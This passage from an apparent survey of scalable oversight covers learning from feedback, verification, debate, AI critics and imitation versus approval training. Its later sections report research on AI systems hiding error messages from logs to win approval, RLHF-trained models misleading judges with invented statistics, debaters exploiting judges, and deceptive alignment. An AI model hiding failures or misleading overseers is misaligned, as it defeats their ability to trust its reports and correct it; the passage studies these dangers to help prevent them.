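This does not show which of the two the teacher liked, so the learner needs comments on other attempts. The comment "I think Yellow is bad", with a score of −16, counts directly against yellow objects, whatever the learner has just collected.

A second version, the "pragmatic" learner, also drew conclusions from what teachers left out. It took the phrase "pink circles" on its own as praise for pink circles, and assumed that anything unmentioned was probably not worth collecting. A third learner was a small neural network trained on the earlier conversations. The researchers paired the three learners with 148 new human teachers and measured their average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

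| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simplest version | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic version | 42.8% |
| Human learners, from the first experiment | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner did nearly as well as people, even though only the human learners saw their scores after each round. In a separate test on messages from many teachers, it reached 58.2% when it learned only from descriptions, 50.4% from judgements of attempts and 31.7% from suggested choices. It therefore learned least from suggested choices, the messages closest to corrections, but in this game those usually referred to a whole corner of the screen without saying which objects there were good.

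Treating features that teachers didn't mention as unimportant improved the score by about eight percentage points, but this works only if teachers mention what matters. An overseer who doesn't notice an important feature won't mention it, and a pragmatic learner would then wrongly infer that it was unimportant. The teachers here could see the value of every object, and with that view they could have played well themselves, as the solo players who scored 168 in the other game did.

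### The message in a demonstration

Demonstrators also choose what to emphasise. A cook who wants a beginner to learn about raw chicken may make a show of washing their hands. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2026), which they first presented at a conference in 2016, describe this with a formula:

P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | path)^α.

People doing a task take an efficient path, but when they are demonstrating it, they prefer a path from which an observer would infer the right reward. The parameter α measures the strength of this preference.

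In one of their experiments, 58 people crossed a grid of tiles to reach a goal. Stepping on each of three colours was either safe or lost them points, and they knew which colours were safe. Half of them only had to do well. The other half learned that another person would watch their path and then have to cross a different grid. The first group took direct routes. The second group went out of their way to step on safe coloured tiles and sometimes walked back and forth over them. They revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 in the first group.

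The researchers then ran a standard algorithm for inferring rewards on both sets of paths. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it, although it treated both groups as just doing it. A learner that copied the paths directly would have copied the detours too, so whether a teaching demonstration helps depends on whether the learner infers the purpose behind it.

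People do not always demonstrate this way. In the 2023 collecting game, 75% of demonstrations simply achieved the highest possible score, perhaps because eight seconds left little time for anything else.

### Coaches who never played at the top

All these teachers could do the task, or nearly do it. The best data on teachers who can't do a task as well as their pupils come from sport. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) studied 68 head coaches over seven seasons in the NBA, the top American basketball league.

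| Coach's playing career | Number of coaches | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| NBA all-star | 16 | 53.3% |
| Other NBA player | 26 | 48.8% |
| Never played in the NBA | 26 | 44.5% |

Over an 82-game season, the gap between the top and bottom rows is about seven wins. Better teams might hire more famous coaches, so Goodall and colleagues adjusted for differences between teams and for what each team paid its players. Depending on the adjustments, having a former all-star as coach was associated with a winning percentage 5.9 to 11.4 points higher. They also followed teams that changed coach. Before the change, teams that later hired former NBA players and teams that didn't both won 42% to 46% of their games. Over the next few years, the teams with former players rose to 51%, while the others fell to 41% and showed no clear recovery.

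*Professional Playing Experience Does Not Lead to Professional Coaching Success* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compared 134 head coaches in American baseball, basketball and football and found no significant link between playing experience and the share of games won. But it included only coaches who had lasted the equivalent of three full seasons. If unsuccessful coaches without playing careers lost their jobs sooner, those who remained would look as good as the former players. Goodall and colleagues also found that having been an all-star predicted success better than the number of years played, so the benefit may come from excellence as a player rather than experience alone.

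Coaching experience may make up for some of the disadvantage. In *Does Possessing Elite Technical Experience Lead to Future Leadership Success?*, Slonaker found that head coaching experience consistently predicted a team's results in American college basketball.

Coaches are an imperfect analogy for overseers who can only comment. Someone who never played in the NBA may still know how to demonstrate a good pass. Coaches also choose who plays, so a team's record depends on more than what they say. Players may listen more carefully to a former star, whereas a reward model weights everyone's judgments equally unless its designers decide otherwise. Most importantly, NBA players already have the skills that a coach asks them to use, which in machine learning terms means they have excellent coverage.

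### Talking physics without doing it

Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans study people who can discuss a skill fluently without being able to practise it. They call this ability interactional expertise. Their examples in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) include specialist journalists and coaches who never played. They also propose a bold hypothesis, which they admit may be wrong, that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone.

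Researchers usually test interactional expertise with the imitation game, in which a judge questions a practitioner and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that people who had spent long enough among a group's speakers passed as members, and others did not. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly ten years among such physicists. But the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove stylistic clues.

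An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, shows what such a person can contribute. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, and that the full detector would gain the remaining improvement from being a hundred times longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement of the light that the full detector would need. It had not, and Barish accepted that the new arrangement could bring new noise, though only of a kind that engineers could deal with. Collins could not have built either machine, but he found a step in Barish's reasoning that needed defending, which counts as a critique under the dividing test. However, he was drawing on the objections of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for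 himself, he ended up in another dispute with the physicists. Collins and Evans describe that attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) tested larger groups. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Three groups of judges then tried to tell the genuine accounts from the pretended ones: 46 blind people, 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and 136 sighted people who seldom met anyone blind.

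The coefficients in Arsal and colleagues' statistical model give an estimate of how well each group could tell genuine accounts of being blind from imitations. With no bias towards either answer, the blind judges would have been right about 68% of the time, the specialists 63% and the other sighted judges 59%. Long contact with blind people thus seems to have given the specialists some of the blind judges' advantage, although some of the gap between groups may be due to chance. The judges may also have recognised some accounts by their length, since the genuine ones averaged 338 words and the imitations 184.

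These tests show that people can learn to talk and judge like practitioners, but nobody in them had to teach, so they don't show that a pupil would improve by listening to such people. The ability also depends on having practitioners to talk to. Collins and Evans suggest that a person's command of a specialist language would fade or become distorted without regular contact with those who do the work. Collins had a community of physicists to learn from. If an AI system does work that no human can do, its overseers could learn to discuss that work only from the system itself.

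## How well can people judge work they could not have produced?

An overseer who can only comment has to tell good work from bad without being able to do the work. For some tasks this is easy. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve because the player has to try many candidates. Anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by looking for each digit once in every row, column and box. Formal proofs are also easy to check, because a computer can verify every step.

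Some work is hard to check even for people who could have done it. A programmer can hide a security hole in a single place, but a reviewer has to search the whole program to find it. A flawed plan may look sound for years before its effects become clear.

### Is checking generally easier than producing?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano argued from experience in research and development that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had seemed to argue that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. If Christiano is right, people can hand over work they could not do themselves and still notice when it is bad.

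John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth thinks the intuition comes from what computer scientists call NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding a solution to such a problem can be much harder than checking one, but that is little evidence about problems outside the class. For example, it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

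A commenter on the post gives a more everyday example. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if the producer also supplies the two primes. Another commenter argues that verification in general properly means checking a solution together with the evidence for it. An overseer can therefore make judging easier by accepting only work that comes with evidence they can follow.

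One of Wentworth's critics argues that overseers can also send back anything doubtful. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and can't tell whether the one you get is tall enough, you can ask for a taller one. Wentworth replies that this fails against an adversary, who will look for work that seems clearly fine but isn't. On this view, writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure.

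The critic accepts that finding a hole can be very hard, but says that confirming one is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out. The critic cites a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the entries' tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth counters that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases, so not having seen any proves little. The critic answers that in software a demonstration can settle the dispute, because whoever claims to have found a hole can attack the program through it. A third participant points out that fixing every flaw an AI reports does not show that there are none left.

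Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), with examples from ordinary life. A desk may put your neck at an awkward angle, and by the time it hurts you may not connect the pain with the desk. If a hundred people each build one part of an expensive product and it fails at launch, a worker may be unable to tell whether their own part was at fault. A LessWrong commenter adds ideas that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Some of these mistakes took decades to discover.

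Several commenters object that Wentworth attacks the claim that checking work is easy, while Christiano claimed only that checking it is easier than producing it. A buyer may overlook a refrigerator's faults but would still do far worse building one from scratch. Wentworth replies that, for a dangerous AI system, delegation would fail if even one property vital to people's survival were hard to verify.

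The commenters are right about the wording, but Wentworth's question matters more for comment-only oversight. Someone who cannot do a task at all will always find judging it easier than doing it, but a learner needs a judge who is right often enough, including about the mistakes that particular learner makes. Swamy and colleagues tested what is simple for a network to learn, and found that small reward models judged summaries well. Researchers have to measure people's accuracy separately.

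### Testing a judge against an expert

The usual test puts the model between two people. A non-expert, who knows less than the model, supervises it with whatever help the researchers want to test. An expert, who knows more than both, only marks the final result. Ajeya Cotra named this design "sandwiching" in 2021. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that researchers measure success by the gap between what the non-expert achieves and what an expert supervisor would have achieved. If non-experts judge 55% of answers correctly by themselves and 75% with help, and experts judge 95% correctly, the help has closed half the gap.

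This design addresses the weakness of most experiments on comments, because its judges could not have done the task themselves. In an encouraging early example from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy does better than either the person or the model alone as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it takes no skill at judging the model's answers, and the benefit shrinks as models learn more.

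Sandwich tests also need experts who are better than the model, and Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pointed out that eventually there will be no such experts. One alternative is to plant a flaw in a piece of work and see whether the judge prefers the original. Nobody has to know how good the original was, since the altered version is almost certainly worse. However, it is hard to plant flaws that resemble the ones a model would produce on its own.

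### Twenty minutes of research, and more confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments, with two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose topics that participants would know very little about. In both experiments the model was right about 75% of the questions.

In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they made a guess, questioned an OpenAI model from 2023 for as long as they liked, and could then revise their guess. Half of them first read arguments by the model for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%.

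Participants did show some judgement. They typically moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, but they multiplied the odds they gave it by only 2.2, compared with about 4.5 when it was right. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the truth from several replies. In another 20, the model had simply given the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions will not help when a model's mistakes are consistent.

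Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but people who read both were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

The judges in the second experiment had much better conditions. They were 106 freelancers in the UK who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

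| Group | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and own research | 53 or so | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research questions | 53 or so | 73% |
| Own research only | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone | – | 75% |

After their research, people in both of the main groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who expects the model to be right may find support online for one of its claims and take that as support for its conclusion. Later participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not remove the effect.

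The suggested research questions may have failed because they were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert anywhere useful. The ten people who worked without AI are too few for firm conclusions, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 58% or less. Selecting overseers carefully might therefore achieve more than this kind of assistance.

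An accuracy of 74% also overstates how useful these judges would be as trainers. Someone who approves every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, but every answer gets the same score, which gives reinforcement learning no signal. Judges are useful for training when they recognise the wrong answers, and confidence in the model does the most harm on those answers.

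### Critics that point out flaws

If flaws are easier to confirm than to find, an AI critic could find them and leave the overseer to confirm them. Saunders and colleagues tried this with summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues with computer code in 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that such critiques helped people notice flaws, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so a stronger critic may only keep pace with a stronger learner.

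Leike's talk describes an OpenAI critic trained to point out bugs that people had inserted into ChatGPT's code and recorded. It missed far fewer of these bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did. The team then tested whether the critic helped people tell working programs from broken ones when they could not run the code. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". People with the critic did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

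The same talk describes an attempt to make the work itself easier to judge. A team trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly and convince a small checker, a second model to convince the checker of wrong solutions, and the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's work. When the team trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. However, training for clarity left the first model solving fewer problems than it could have.

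Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models they tried, and made no difference in the other two.

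The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judge also did much less checking of its own once a critic joined in, and summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. That is valuable in training because approving bad work teaches the learner to repeat it, whereas rejecting good work only withholds a reward.

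Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A single critique would suit a human overseer well because it is easy to produce and quick to read. But all the judges were models, the problems had answers a computer could check, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

AI helpers also have biases. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare two designs for machine-learning experiments that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two designs affected their choices. They gave credit for specific detail, clear procedure and conventional methods, even when the flaw was in those features. Real proposals rarely come with a sound version for comparison, so models probably do worse in practice. Models may also favour longer answers and their own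 work, a habit also seen in Epoch AI's tests. A helper that shares the learner's training is especially risky because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, systems with the same weights and data tend to make related mistakes.

### Specialists who can say only "not this one"

Some tasks are too broad for any one expert, but several experts each understand a part. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be quite sure that the heart is not the problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from judgments that rule out an answer, without anyone knowing the right answers.

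Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that field. A yes identifies the answer. If there are at least three options, a no rules out one without showing which of the others is correct, so it counts as a comment under the dividing test.

Suppose an illness has four possible causes: heart, lungs, kidneys or nerves. Specialists have ruled out one cause in each of 300 cases. If the model's diagnosis is right, it can't be the cause that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it is one of three wrong options, and since the researchers chose the specialist at random, there is a one in three chance that it is the option ruled out. A model with accuracy A therefore avoids the ruled-out option in a share of cases

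q = A + (1 − A) × 2/3.

Solving for A gives

A = 3q − 2,

or, for K options, A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2). If the model chose the ruled-out cause in 30 of the 300 cases, q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. This fits the reasoning above, because a model that is wrong in 90 cases should hit the ruled-out option in about 30 of them.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, but it is noisy. In this example its standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if the specialists had supplied the right answer in all 300 cases. To match a set of right answers, the researchers need

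1 + (K − 2)/A

times as many negative ones. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, that is about 3.9 times as many, or nearly 1,160 cases. The cost rises steeply when there are many options or the model is weak.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers. With 300 negative labels on medical exam questions, the estimates averaged 92.7%, the same as the model's accuracy on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, they averaged 77%, close to the true 78%, but single estimates varied by about 12 points. The method did poorly when a model had to sort 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Negative labels gave an accuracy estimate of 11%, with a standard error of 16 points, while the right answers gave 19%. Combining a few right answers with many negative labels gave steadier estimates than either kind alone.

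The researchers also used the negative labels to improve AI systems. Two programs searched for better ways to organise several calls to a language model and kept the arrangements that scored well. These arrangements did better than human-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. The researchers tried both q and the corrected estimate as the score and reported whichever worked better, which makes the results look a little stronger than they are.

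No specialists took part. The researchers generated the negative labels from the known answers, so the labels contained no mistakes. Mistakes by real specialists would matter because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1, which is 3 with four options and 15 with sixteen. The formula also relies on the specialist being chosen at random. If specialists could volunteer whatever they were surest of, they might rule out only absurd options. The model would avoid those, and the formula would put its accuracy at 100%.

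The method also requires a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be turned into a choice from such a list, such as finding a fault in a large service, where each team of engineers can say whether the fault is in its own component. But nobody could write such a list for a new proof or a safety assessment.

### Debate and recursive help

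In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge only has to follow objections and not find them.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some participants instead consulted a single adviser who argued for an assigned statement, which was false half the time.

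| What the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvements in the first and third rows are statistically significant, but the one in the second row is not, so it is uncertain whether people learned anything they could apply to a related question. Debate helped people who had started with false beliefs, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time would still reward the false statement about 42% of the time.

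The comparison with a single adviser is also an easy test for debate. In practice, an overseer would consult a model that argues for the answer it considers right, and trusting such a model can work well, as it would have in the confirmation-bias experiments. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using a method like debate had beaten people who consulted a modern leading model in this way, and Carro and colleagues' experiment does not provide one.

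Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges brought no significant improvement. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, those in a minority gave up correct answers more readily than incorrect ones, while the opposite happened in more varied panels. Carro and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies that used debate to train models. In one, debate reduced cheating compared with ordinary AI feedback, but in the other, the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

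In recursive help, an overseer splits a large question into parts and gives them to AI helpers, which split them further until each part is simple enough to answer or check. Wentworth objects that every handover can introduce another flaw that the person delegating doesn't know to look for. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that either debate or recursive help can yet deal with evidence that shares hidden assumptions. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four games between models, including debate. In every game, the overseers' success rate fell as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

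These methods have had little practical use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production, though laboratories may not publish everything they do. They think AI will produce too much work for humans to oversee long before the work becomes too difficult for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". People in his position could judge much of the work but rarely read it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly ask staff to explain a piece of work without AI help, and that staff who cannot explain it stop developing it until they can.

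The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Even overseers who read everything may therefore find less to comment on.

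## Is it safer to train a system to imitate its overseer or to win its approval?

Approval-based training teaches a system to do what its overseer rates highly. If the overseer misses a mistake and approves the work, the system learns to repeat it. Imitation doesn't reward a system for finding mistakes the overseer will miss, because the system is trained to do what the overseer would do, however the result looks. People who can only comment have to rely on approval, so they need to know what risks it adds.

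### The case for a copy

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do if they were operating it by remote control, and does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". An accurate copy of you won't hatch an elaborate plan to take over the world if you wouldn't. This rules out most catastrophes without anyone having to foresee each one.

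Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, so training it to imitate people pushes it away from such behaviour.

Most objections to this argument involve some part of the imitator pursuing a goal of its own. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that predicting people well requires choosing what to pay attention to. The part of the system that makes these choices has the goal of predicting accurately, and might try to seize the world's resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has never seen its choices affect anything outside the computation. The simplest explanation of its experience is that they affect nothing outside it, so it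 would have no reason to plan for anything beyond the computation.

Yudkowsky later added that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. An imitator might work out which emails a person would send to get a computer built, but working them out does not send them. A related worry is that a model continuing a story about an AI takeover might act the story out. But human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of their writing would not contain a plan that works.

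David Krueger objected in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so an imitator might learn it instead. Cohen and Hutter reply that the rule has to fit all the training data, and even people's most careful work looks nothing like seizing control of the world to make sure a task succeeds.

Deceptive alignment is harder to dismiss. A system with its own goals might imitate people during training so that training doesn't change those goals, and then pursue them once training ends. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper which set out this danger took its examples from reinforcement learning. They also argue that in an imitator, the scheming part would do nothing during training except let the imitating part work. That needs no intelligence, so further training would probably gradually remove the scheming part. They admit that this is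 not a "knockdown argument" and depends on how the network is built.

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion covers only systems trained purely to imitate people, which excludes today's leading models. They consider agents trained to plan over long periods far more dangerous. Their argument also depends on good imitation, which may not be possible for a learner whose abilities differ from its demonstrator's.

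### When the best imitation is to fail

Christiano gives an example in which a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% of trials the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes 10 seconds. It can also fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

If the robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, its behaviour never matches the person's, because the person never takes that long. If it knocks the pile over every time, it matches the person in 5% of trials, so failing every time is the best imitation by this measure.

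Other measures of similarity lead to the same result. Suppose an observer watches one trial and guesses whether the person or the robot performed it, with each equally likely. A slow success always identifies the robot. If the robot always fails, the observer does best to guess "robot" after a collapse and "person" after a fast success, and is right 97.5% of the time. Failing therefore makes the robot slightly harder to identify. Supervised fine-tuning has the same flaw, because it makes the recorded behaviour more likely, and the collapses are the only recorded behaviour this robot can produce.

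Having the overseer rate the robot's attempts avoids the problem. If the overseer gives 10 points for a fast success, 8 for a slow one and 0 for a collapse, the robot scores higher by stacking slowly than by failing. The overseer only needs to see whether the pile is standing, and doesn't need to be able to stack blocks.

Here the person wants the system to do something the person never does, so "it won't do anything I wouldn't do" is the wrong guarantee to ask for. Christiano calls it sensible to fall back on maximising a score, either one given by a rater or one inferred from the person's goals. But the Arbital post also recommends trying to repair direct imitation, because maximising a score has its own dangers.

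### Rewarding a clean log

One of these dangers is that the overseer rates what they see, which may not be what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The overseer sees only a log, and the assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of it.

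Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. To the overseer, installing only the driver is worth 1 point and installing both is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation lowers the total to −4 if the failure appears in the log and to −5 if the assistant hides it, because the overseer dislikes concealment.

When the log ends after the driver installation, the overseer can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA. If they think the two are equally likely, they would value the log at (−5 + 1)/2 = −2 points.

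| Assistant's policy | CUDA installs | CUDA fails: true value | CUDA fails: value as the overseer sees it | True average | Average as the overseer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on this overseer's approval teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though the overseer dislikes hidden errors and suspects that the assistant might be hiding them. To remove the incentive, the overseer would have to be more than 83% sure that a failure has been hidden when the log shows none. In small simulations, learners switched from hiding errors to reporting them honestly exactly where the theory predicted.

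Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the overseer is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point. But the overseer would rate the resulting silent log at −4.4, and an attempt to install CUDA with any errors reported at −2.5 on average. So the assistant learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

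Lang and colleagues describe two faults that can arise when a system is trained to win approval. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its work look better than it is. In overjustification, it puts too much effort into showing the overseer what it has done, like a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the overseer's view has no random element, and training settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show at least one of the two faults.

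A system that accurately imitates an engineer who reports errors would report them too, regardless of how the log looked. In this example, imitation is safer, as long as someone can demonstrate the installation.

### Do real models learn to mislead people?

The best-known human study of this danger is now in doubt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

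After the training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the work, but the work was correct barely more often. The table shows how often they approved incorrect work.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
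| Programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. For the programming reward, the researchers used the two easiest tests as a stand-in for human judgements, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

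In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report major bugs in the code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They call their evidence partial, but think the bugs alone are serious enough to threaten the conclusions. The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary feedback training, although one corrected experiment cannot show that such training is harmless.

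*Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately reports that after feedback training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In the same marketplace tests, all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common. In tests of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%. Unverified claims and statements that mislead by omission rose by about 4% each. These results do not show how many people the misleading language would fool.

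### Correcting for what the overseer believed

The overseers of OpenAI's robot hand praised it when the camera angle made it look as if it had grasped a ball. Lang and Forré (2025) suggest in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that such feedback is still useful if the training system takes into account what the overseers believed. The praise shows that the overseers value a grasp, so the system should reward real grasps and not the trick.

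Lang and Forré describe each attempt by the features an overseer cares about, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The overseer's rating depends on the features they believe are present, while the attempt's true value depends on the features that are actually there:

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature k) × (value of feature k)

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature k) × (value of feature k).

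The system uses the first equation to work out the values and puts them into the second. Suppose the overseer cares only about the grasp, is 80% sure that the hand holds the ball, and so gives the clip 8 points. A definite grasp must then be worth 10 points. The clip contains no grasp, so it is worth 0.

This works only if the overseer's beliefs vary enough from clip to clip. Suppose the overseer also wants the ball to stay undamaged, and always assumes that a ball in the robot's hand is undamaged. Ratings can then show that the two features are worth 10 points together but not how many each is worth, so a robot that crushes the ball in its hand might deserve 9 points or 1.

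Collecting more comments cannot separate a learner's real errors from an overseer's misconceptions. A model of the overseer's beliefs could, but it would have to be built first. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest that large AI models could supply the features and beliefs for such a model. Their work is theoretical, and an overseer's beliefs may be hardest to model when the overseer barely understands the task.

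Modelling beliefs may also fail to solve the problem of hidden errors. Lang and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the idea in four simulated cases, and it led to the best policy in three, once partly by luck. In the fourth, the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, the assistant went on hiding errors. When CUDA installs, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure. The feedback therefore reflects only the average value of the two kinds of success, and a reward model can fit it perfectly while greatly overvaluing success with error messages turned off.

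### Approval before anyone sees the outcome

The overseer could also judge each action before its consequences appear. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. A learner can therefore discover that an innocent-looking early step makes it easier to cheat later. MONA trains the learner to choose the action with the highest value of

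immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The learner can still follow long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. In the CUDA example, the overseer would rate the installation command and not the log. Turning off the error messages would then earn nothing extra, provided the overseer could read the command and understand what it did.

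Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks:

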